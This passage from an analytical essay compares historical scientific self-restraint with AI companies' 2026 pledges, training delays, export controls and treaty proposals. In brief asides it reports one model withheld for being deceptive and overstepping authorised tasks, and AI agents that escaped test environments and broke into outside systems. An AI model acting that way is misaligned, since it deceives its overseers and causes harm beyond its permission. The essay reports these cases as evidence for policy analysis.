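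The announcement did not trigger a halt, because the policy does not call for one. Some planned safeguards were already under way. Anthropic had launched its security projects by April, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October it met its goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the decision's implications and would report further.

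It is less clear whether meeting the threshold triggered compulsory outside review. The policy requires such review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. The day before the announcement, Anthropic said it did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed it, though it was uncertain. A company can apparently meet the threshold based on its expectations, even if none of its models counts as highly capable.

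On 30 November Amodei announced several further steps, which he presented as voluntary. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend). The company would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

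Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, so the real delay will be somewhat shorter. But Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to safety and security work, and that lost effort is harder to recover. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to develop the next one. Anthropic's own wait, which he called an experiment, is less than a quarter of 60 days.

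Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on news of the six-week delay, at a time when people who work on AI safety were increasingly critical of the company. The delay may therefore have improved its reputation as well as its safeguards. That does not make the delay insincere, but it is little evidence of whether the company would accept a year-long delay that did not please shareholders.

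### Models that companies held back

Anthropic had already restricted a finished model in April of that year, when it decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's ability to exploit software flaws. It gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but was unsure how much better the model was at finding them.

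On 9 June, about two months after the restriction began, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. During that time, the company had given up general sales and defenders had repaired software. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Nobody had shown that the abilities were less dangerous than Anthropic first thought. The company was relying on the new safeguards, much as the biologists of 1975 replaced a halt with containment. Whether that was reasonable depends on how well the safeguards worked, which Anthropic mainly judged itself.

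OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks that users had authorised. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, a delay of roughly a month or two. This is weaker evidence of sacrifice than the Mythos case, because a deceptive model is also a worse product, but the company still had to disappoint customers in a crowded market.

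Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes open-weight models. Once anyone can download a model's trained parameters, Moonshot can no longer withdraw it or filter what people ask, so the company removed cyberattack material from the data it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent.

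Moonshot gave up 9.5 points of a possible 57.5-point gain, or about a sixth. That was a real sacrifice in a field where developers compete on scores, but the public still received a far better hacking tool than the one before. The protection also may not last, because Moonshot published the weights on 4 November and anyone with suitable data and computing power can now train the model further. A user undid a similar precaution in the biological model Evo 2 within a month.

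### The government takes part

Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. The department used export controls, as officials once had against encryption software. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Lawfare describes these events in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An executive order that June had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had specifically disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare argues that the United States nevertheless has a licensing system in practice, since a company that releases a model without official approval now knows it may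 have to withdraw it.

To that extent, the state has begun to replace the companies' own rules on release, though not their rules on training. The state's rules are harder to examine than the companies'. Anthropic publishes its thresholds, however often it revises them. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders could not tell which abilities had led officials to act in June, or what had satisfied them by July.

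### Pressure from staff and critics

AI companies disagree about who should decide when to slow down. In June Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's view that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules. Anthropic did not offer to stop by itself. It argued that a pause by one laboratory would only change who was in front, and that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in different countries to stop on the same terms and check on one another (Quartz, 2026).

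In July, AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of faster AI development, said the incident had forced his company to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare.

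Many employees wanted more than that. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a request from 1,224 employees of leading AI companies for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which probably made it easier for employees to sign if their company had no plans to do so. Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, comparing the coming growth in AI capabilities to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. By September, Amodei was also calling for slower progress, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, though he still rejected a full stop. He fears that authoritarian states would then build the most powerful systems first, and he believes that careful developers can make AI safe.

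His critics compared such statements with his company's actions. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited commitments Anthropic had dropped in February. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers did not necessarily agree on what Anthropic should do instead, since some were accelerationists, who generally want AI to advance faster.

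Six days later, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and staff had found these models hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought they could fix the problems, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

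Keeping a model inside the company would stop criminals from using it through a public product, but it would do much less about the danger that Anthropic's research threshold addresses. An unreleased model can still help build its successor, and it may have more access to sensitive systems inside a laboratory than outside one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

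## When restraint held and when it was lost

Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if others did not after less than two and a half years. The biologists of 1974 had no inspectors or formal penalties, yet as far as anyone knows, none broke their halt. The table compares these and the other cases on six features that might explain why some regimes lasted and others did not. "Capable actors" are the people or organisations that could have done the restricted work at the time.

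| Case | Capable actors | Who enforced | Could others see a breach? | Private reward for proceeding | Hostile rivals | Defined end point | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | A few laboratories | Nobody | Yes, in print | Credit, funding | Germany | None | Eroded |
| Fission papers, 1940 | A few American laboratories | Journal editors | Yes, before printing | Low; papers kept their original date | Germany | None fixed | Held, then replaced by the state |
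| UN control of uranium, 1946 | One country with the bomb, others able to follow | Nobody; a UN authority was planned | Yes, by design | A bomb | United States and Soviet Union | None | Never took effect |
| Recombinant DNA halt, 1974–75 | Few laboratories, but rising | Nobody | Mostly after publication | Credit | None known | Planned conference | Held |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, from 1976 | Many laboratories | NIH | Slowly | Credit, later profit | None known | Yearly review | Relaxed on evidence |
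| Review of cryptography papers, from 1981 | A few dozen researchers, later many more | Nobody | Partly | Low at first | Foreign governments | Two-year trial | Eroded |
| Encryption export controls, to 2000 | Many companies and programmers | US government | Sales yes, online copies hardly | High | Foreign governments | None | Eroded |
| Screening of DNA orders, from 2009 | Dozens of companies | The companies | Only through test orders | Lower costs | None | None | Undecided |
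| H5N1 pause, 2012–13 | A small group of laboratories | Nobody | Mostly after publication | Credit | None | 60 days, then extended | Held |
| Gain-of-function funding rules, from 2014 | Many laboratories | US funders | Partly | Credit, grants | None | None fixed | Replaced by the state |
| Edited embryos, from 2015 | Many scientists and clinics | National governments, unevenly | After a birth | Fame, later investment | None | Conditions, no date | Eroded |
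| Mirror bacteria, from 2024 | None yet | Some funders | Probably, given the cost | Low | None | Conditions, no date | Held so far |
| AI developers' promises to stop, from 2023 | A handful of leading companies | The companies | Poorly | Very high | Other companies and countries | None | Eroded; release rules partly replaced by the state |

### Disputed entries

The 1974 halt held only among scientists who accepted it. Grace cites revelations after the Soviet Union fell that Soviet weapons researchers had used recombinant DNA techniques to engineer pathogens. There is no evidence that they did so during the seven months of the halt, but Berg's committee may have faced a hostile rival without knowing it, so the entry in the table can be no stronger than "none known".

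The signatories of the H5N1 pause promised only to allow time for discussion, and they allowed more than they had promised. Critics could still call the pause eroded, because the signatories resumed work without showing that the danger had fallen. US funders then took over the pause's function, which is why the next row is labeled "replaced by the state".

Classifying the restraint on edited embryos as eroded is harder to defend, because He Jiankui had not signed the 2015 appeals and the restraint arguably held among its participants. It counts as eroded here because the appeals addressed everyone able to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and Chinese guidelines already forbade him to do so.

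Anthropic publicly rewrote its promise before it ever had to stop, which counts as "eroded" because the term covers abandoning a promise as well as breaking it. DNA screening is undecided because the 2023 test orders do not show how often a real attacker would succeed. Encryption export controls were never self-restraint, but they are a useful test of what a determined government can enforce.

### One defector is enough

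Most of these regimes fail if a single capable actor goes ahead. Suppose there are *n* such actors, and each independently decides to proceed with probability *p*. The chance that they all refrain is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.05, this is about 23% for five actors and 87% for 40. To reduce the risk for 40 actors to 23%, each would have to be about eight times less likely to proceed.

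Gregory Breit reduced the number of people who had to cooperate by turning to journal editors instead of every laboratory. Reducing that number can help as much as persuading people.

The risk also grows if actors face the same choice every year. If each of five actors has a 1% chance of proceeding each year, the chance that at least one does is about 5% in the first year and 39% over ten years. With 40 actors, the ten-year chance is 98%. In practice, someone who refrained last year will probably refrain again, so the true figures should be lower. But new people enter the field and the work usually gets cheaper, which raises *p*.

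Actors also influence one another, which changes the risk even within a single year. If all 40 always reached the same judgement, they would in effect make one decision, and the risk would fall from 87% to 5%. If they were equally likely to follow a common judgement or decide separately, it would be about 46%. Biologists who had read the same letter and knew its signers were probably closer to a common judgement than the simple formula implies.

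Shared thinking can lead a whole group into the same mistake, and it can produce many capable actors at once. Ord reports that after learning of fission, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer each thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another. One actor's decision can also change everyone else's, as when the French report convinced Fermi that there was no longer a secret to keep.

### The unilateralist's curse

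Someone who abandons a group's restraint may sincerely want to do good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member would go ahead with a project only if it benefited everyone. Each member estimates the benefit with some random error. The project goes ahead if even one member thinks it worthwhile, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate. Harmful projects therefore go ahead too often, even though nobody is selfish and the group's average estimate may be right.

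If the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true value is one standard deviation of those errors below zero, each person has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project beneficial. With only four people, the chance that someone will go ahead is about even.

"The Unilateralist's Curse" suggests that the secret of the hydrogen bomb may have been lost because one group acted alone while others held back. Only about four governments are thought to have known how the bomb worked in the late 1970s, and each had kept the mechanism secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it because they believed secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

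The same problem arises when one person can spoil something that needs everyone's help. For example, one group's refusal was enough to end Szilard's 1939 pact.

People can avoid the unilateralist's curse by leaving the decision to a group, and Bostrom and colleagues give the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments as an example. If they cannot consult one another, each can demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, a person who knows that three others could also act should proceed only if the project looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. The LessWrong post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* therefore disputes the idea that the curse affects all agents, however rational. The objection is right in principle, but real people often fail to make the adjustment. Some scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans advised him against them,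 but he went ahead.

When a group makes the decision, the outcome can depend on who belongs to it. People who think a line of research is too dangerous may never learn to do it, so a vote among those with the necessary skills would favour going ahead. The decision to end the H5N1 pause had this weakness, because the flu researchers who had signed the pause made that decision themselves.

A norm of deferring to the group could also suppress dissent that later proves valuable. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most people with access to them presumably would not have. They reply that people may be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well. This is a fair reason for caution about historical examples, but it does not show that the norm would have done more good than harm.

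### Penalties, harm and the gain from going first

The value of *p* depends partly on what an actor stands to gain or lose. Leaving conscience aside, an actor has reason to comply if

*d* × *L* + *s* × *H* > *G*

Here *d* is the chance of getting caught, *L* is the resulting loss, *H* is the expected harm from the work, *s* is the share of that harm that falls on the actor, and *G* is the gain from going first.

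Suppose being first is worth $1 million to a laboratory, but it would lose $10 million in grants if caught breaking the rules. It has reason to comply if the chance of getting caught is above 10%, even if it would suffer none of the harm. Now suppose a scientist has only signed a pledge, and would lose standing worth $500,000 by breaking it. That scientist would come out ahead by breaking the pledge even if discovery were certain.

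*To regulate or not* (2019) includes the expected penalty in a model of AI development. Teams share a market in proportion to their speed, and careless teams may be found out and lose their share. If one of two equally fast teams doubles its speed by skipping precautions, it gets two-thirds of the market instead of half. Other costs aside, it gains on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%.

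The share *s* is usually small, because most of the people an accident would harm work elsewhere. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much this matters when companies also compete for a prize. In an illustrative example, three competing companies get through the most dangerous stage of AI development in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a rule that bound them all. Adding companies makes each one race harder. If one slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way, so the industry gets much less than the full benefit. The 69-month figure depends on assumed risks and rewards, but the reasoning applies to any field where the winner keeps the prize and everyone shares the danger.

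This helps explain why funders have succeeded where pledges lapsed. A funder can raise *L* by threatening a scientist's other grants, or those of the whole university. It can also remove much of *G*, because an experiment that nobody funds brings no credit. When the H5N1 pause ended, NIH could still delay the work it funded, whatever the signatories had decided.

Funders have been poor at detecting violations. NIH's recombinant DNA office learned from a reporter that a laboratory had broken the rules during insulin research, and the laboratory received no penalty. Most researchers probably complied because the rules let them continue their work without too much difficulty, and because they did not want to risk NIH's response.

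An enforcer is also more reliable if it gains little from the work it controls. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, observes that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but give them little credit for approving something useful. This makes regulators cautious, sometimes too cautious. Research funders have less reason for caution, because their officials chose the project and want it to succeed.

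Pledges can work when *G* is small. In 1974 a laboratory that waited could expect its competitors to wait too, and it had other experiments to do. Anthropic had no such assurance, and falling behind its competitors could have done it serious harm. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. By the same reasoning, the accord should do little to slow them, since according to Gan it has no penalties and no limit on speed.

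### When everyone races

The gain from going first depends on what rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Teams differ in skill, and each decides how careful to be. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can win by taking fewer of them. The fewer precautions the winner took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Each team cuts precautions until a further increase in its chance of winning is no longer worth the added danger.

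The race is more dangerous if cutting precautions helps a team more than skill does, or if the teams strongly dislike a rival winning. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. Suppose each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and skill varies by as much as a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If everyone knows every team's skill, the chance with two teams rises to 67%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut corners to stay ahead.

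Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only how careful to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race or pause, and allows the harm from a disaster to exceed the benefit of winning. If the disaster would be severe enough, each country does better by pausing, whatever the other does. If it would be less severe, each prefers to pause only if it trusts the other to do so. Under some conditions, the leader pauses but the country behind races, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Stalin was in a similar position to the country behind in 1946, although the United States had not paused either.

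*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Both race if the risk of a shared disaster is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can last, and at high risk, constant racing is no longer stable. Restraint is harder to sustain if the companies can hide their progress, because a company that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

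Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes things worse, while Armstrong and colleagues found that more information increases the danger. The findings differ because of what people learn and when. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams learn who is ahead and then choose their precautions once, while in Fudenberg and Koh's, each company can watch its rival and react. A regime should therefore make it easy to see whether members are complying, but publishing exactly how close they are to one another could do harm. In 1939 the French could see neither, and wrongly assumed that Szilard had dropped his plan.

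### Testing simpler explanations

Several simpler explanations fit part of the table, but each has at least one case that counts strongly against it.

Small fields should make restraint easier, because people know one another and anyone who breaks an agreement loses the respect of colleagues. The 1974 halt and the early years of cryptography review fit this explanation. Fission in 1939 fits it worst, because the agreement collapsed within weeks even though only two groups were attempting the crucial measurement.

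Outside enforcement explains why NIH could bind scientists who disagreed with its rules. But it wasn't enough to preserve export controls on encryption, most of which the government gave up despite having criminal penalties and a powerful intelligence agency. Enforcement doesn't seem to be necessary either, since nobody enforced the 1974 halt.

Another possibility is that restraint lasts only until there is money to be made. Mirror bacteria fit this well, because researchers lose almost nothing by giving them up. The worst fit is Genentech and Eli Lilly, which hoped to profit from recombinant DNA but voluntarily submitted their production plans, even though NIH had no direct power over their private research. The rules made production slower and more expensive without forbidding it, which a company can accept much more easily than a ban.

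Restraint may also depend less on a technology's total value than on how much of that value any one country or company can capture. Korzekwa puts the possible benefit of geoengineering, deliberate intervention to cool the climate, at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. Yet the countries and companies that stand to gain most have not pursued it. He says it is unclear how much of the benefit any one of them could capture, and considers this the biggest reason to doubt that they resisted a strong incentive.

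A short, fixed term gives people a reason to wait, as in 1974 and 2012. Breit's censorship system fits this pattern worst, because it had no closing date yet held until the government took over. The physicists had the war as a reason to continue. A fixed term does not always lead to a clear ending, as the review of cryptography papers began as a two-year trial and faded away over a decade or more.

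Fear of legislation encouraged scientists to write their own rules at Asilomar and helped the NSA get a voluntary review. Maas writes in Verfassungsblog that even a nonexistent law held back mechanised sawmills, which went undeveloped in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Fear of legislation explains mirror life worst, since the scientists who renounced it asked funders and institutions to prohibit the work, which is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid outside control.

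The incentive condition fits more of the cases than any of these explanations, because a weak penalty may be enough when the gain is small. But this flexibility also makes it hard to disprove, since one can usually find some gain or penalty afterward that explains what happened. The hardest case for it to explain is He Jiankui, who risked his career and freedom for an experiment with little medical value. He probably misjudged either the reward or the reaction.

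### What the sample leaves out

Thirteen cases are too few to separate the effects of six features, especially as the cases are not independent. Eight of them come from just four fields, two from each. Paul Berg and David Baltimore helped to organise Asilomar and signed one of the 2015 appeals on embryos, and many later organisers deliberately copied the biologists.

Famous episodes also get a disproportionate share of attention. Hatz reviewed dozens of works on the nuclear analogy alone, while Maas has listed about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, held back or abandoned a technology, and says many of them need much more analysis.

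A list of known cases may omit restraint that was never formally declared. For years, climate scientists avoided research on geoengineering because of an informal taboo that had no signed letter or start date. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. If nobody had broken it, historians might have assumed that the subject was uninteresting. Secret breaches are just as easy to miss, so it is hard to say whether the known cases overstate or understate how common restraint is.

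Most of the hazards either turned out to be small or have never materialised, so the cases provide limited evidence about containment itself. Recombinant DNA proved almost harmless, and nobody has made a mirror bacterium. The main biological barrier of the 1970s, disabled *E. coli*, was also weaker than it looked. The geneticist George Church told Grace that when his group retested the disabled bacteria, these could survive on the contents of ordinary bacteria that had broken open. Such broken cells might have been plentiful in sewers or the human gut.

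Nuclear weapons are the only hazard in the table that has killed people on a large scale. The physicists who kept their results out of the journals in 1940 were not trying to stop such weapons from being built, and many of them soon began working on one.

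## What the record predicts for AI

Judging by the earlier cases, AI companies will probably find it hard to keep any promise that requires a large sacrifice. Agreement is easier because there are few of them. But each stands to earn a great deal by going ahead with development, people outside the company would suffer most of the harm from a disaster, and nobody has the power over these companies that NIH had over biologists.

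### The conditions in December 2026

Four companies had models of nearly equal ability in October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis: 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Four is a small number of companies to bring into an agreement, but Moonshot publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips could build on its latest model even if all four stopped.

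Open-weight models are generally a few months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each major release with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Several flagship releases since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, with no steady trend. The true gap may be wider, since companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Even so, a company that withholds a dangerous ability can probably delay its spread by months rather than years, much as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

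The commercial reward for continuing is far larger than in any earlier case. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, or more than $100 billion a year. At its recent rate of sales, the company would take in about $81 billion a year. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, concludes that annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

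A company that stopped training new models could keep earning money from its existing ones, but it would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues wrote in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Anthropic's prospectus shows the conflict. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same document as the company's plan to have AI improve itself because it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. He also took it to mean that Anthropic would adopt most of its own proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic took some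 of those steps alone, but they were short ones.

No funder can easily change these incentives. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, so threatening to withdraw a federal grant would put little pressure on it. Investors and cloud companies could attach conditions to their money or machines, but they profit when the work goes ahead. A government can impose conditions by law, but the US government wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, which gives it a reason to be lenient with them.

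### AI chips as a scarce input

Control over advanced chips comes closest to the leverage NIH had. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and few companies can supply them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the machines that print their finest circuits. The Soviet Union found more uranium once it looked, but a country without an advanced chip industry would need many years to build one.

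The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this too. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

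Exporters also need licences for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where officials see a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, notes exemptions for companies headquartered in America that file monthly reports, and for the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions.

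"Significant" means more than 12 million units, where a chip's units are its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or some 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At half their peak speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 15 days. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took roughly four times as many operations to train, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Without a licence, a Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model of that size in about two months.

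The rule is meant to hold back China rather than AI in general, and it sets no limit on what American developers can train. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export office, described its aim as closing a way around existing restrictions, and said the United States wanted the world to adopt American technology for legitimate uses. The rule resembles Groves's attempt to corner uranium for America and its allies much more than the 1946 plan for a single international authority. It also removed an unenforced control on the export of some model weights, so officials now regulate the machines more tightly than the models trained on them.

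Enforcement has been incomplete. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces, had reached China. The firm thinks Chinese developers may now train their models domestically and run them overseas.

Better algorithms weaken chip controls even without smuggling. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, they would fall 81-fold in four years, so 760 H100s could do what would take about 60,000 today. Chips also get cheaper. If computing power per dollar rose by 40 per cent a year as well, the cost of a fixed level of ability would fall 4.2-fold annually, and a $100 million training run would cost about $320,000 after four years.

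Leading developers benefit from the same improvements, so chip controls can keep a rival behind for longer than they can keep it from gaining any particular ability. This makes them more useful to a government that wants to win a race than to one that wants to prevent a specific danger.

### Four readings of the precedents

The 1974 halt before Asilomar supports the view of the conference's admirers that scientists can recognise a danger early, stop, and start again with safeguards. But the halt was short and narrow, and the people who agreed to it had no customers waiting. Anthropic's six-week training delay, the nearest equivalent in AI, suggests only that a company can stop briefly when it will not fall far behind its competitors.

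Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute draw the opposite lesson. They describe developers as stuck in a collective action problem. In 2025 they estimated that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. Even a joint American and Chinese halt might gain only a couple of years unless it covered other countries too. The 1939 fission pact and Anthropic's abandoned promise both support their doubts about pledges. Their remedy, an international agreement, has less support. The US government gave up most of its encryption controls even though they had the force of law, and the great powers never agreed on the Baruch Plan.

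Opponents of control can cite cryptography to argue that restrictions leave honest users exposed while copies spread anyway and foreign firms take the market. This argument proved largely right about encryption, because people could protect themselves with the methods the NSA wanted to restrict. AI that finds software flaws is partly similar, since a program's owners can use it to make repairs. But a person who used AI to design a pathogen would need to succeed only once, while everyone else waited for a vaccine. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a time. Cryptography is thus a good guide to only some AI abilities, which is a reason to restrict different abilities separately.

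A fourth group values insiders' rules mainly as drafts of later laws. NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost at once, and a Senate bill of 2026 would make much of the DNA companies' 2009 agreement mandatory. This view fits the most cases, but insiders may draft rules that suit themselves, and lawmakers may take many years to act. Mark and Scher think US agencies would need a new law from Congress before they could require approval for AI models, and that even then their rulemaking might be too slow for the technology. They suggest the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying dangerous AI research, but Congress passed that act in 1946, after the atomic bomb had been used and its danger was clear.

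### Treaties and bans

In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was both broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and strong public support. Like the 2015 summit statement on edited embryos, this statement has the weakness of not specifying who decides when its conditions are met.

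Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a council led by the United States and China would make the decisions. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which is less than DeepSeek-R1 needed, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their peak speed, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

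The limit on clusters revives the best idea in the Acheson–Lilienthal report. A large unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, just as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been. Inspectors would look for hidden chips by following the supply chain, monitoring electricity use and talking to whistleblowers.

The draft also prohibits research that would make AI more capable in general. Without this ban, a training run of 10²² operations could match a run of 10²⁴ today in a little over four years, if progress continued at its historical rate. A single discovery could also bring a sudden jump. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, which is around two years' progress at that rate. Scher and colleagues think the research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this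 work.

The earlier cases give little support for that hope. The NSA's voluntary review worked for a field of a few dozen cryptographers and faded as the field grew. A research ban would have legal force, but officials would have to judge which ideas were dangerous, and an idea is far easier to hide than a data centre.

Scher and colleagues concede that a country could break out of their proposed treaty quickly, because it would leave existing chips in place. Baruch's plan had the same problem with reactors and separation plants. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might extend the warning time to a decade or more, but people would lose AI services they already use, so the treaty keeps the chips as a compromise. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that governments do not yet want such a treaty, and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

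Hatz describes several less drastic proposals in her review of nuclear analogies. "Chips for Peace", modelled on President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, would combine regulation at home with shared benefits and limits on chip sales to countries that stayed out. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" would deter each great power from trying to dominate the others with superintelligence, because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. This needs no treaty, but a government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack without cause.

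Hatz argues that such comparisons can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ, because they provide concepts, give warnings about approaches that failed, and make bold proposals easier to discuss. She is right about the warnings. The Baruch Plan, for instance, gives good reason to expect that a rival will reject any treaty that preserves one country's lead. The third use calls for more caution, because a plan that statesmen once took seriously would not necessarily have worked.

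### Where the analogies break

Most earlier proposals for self-restraint came from scientists, who wanted credit and grants. The main AI developers are companies with shareholders, customers and very high costs, which makes a voluntary halt less likely. Enforcement could be easier, however, because a company has offices, bank accounts and a few very large data centres, so a determined government can locate and fine it.

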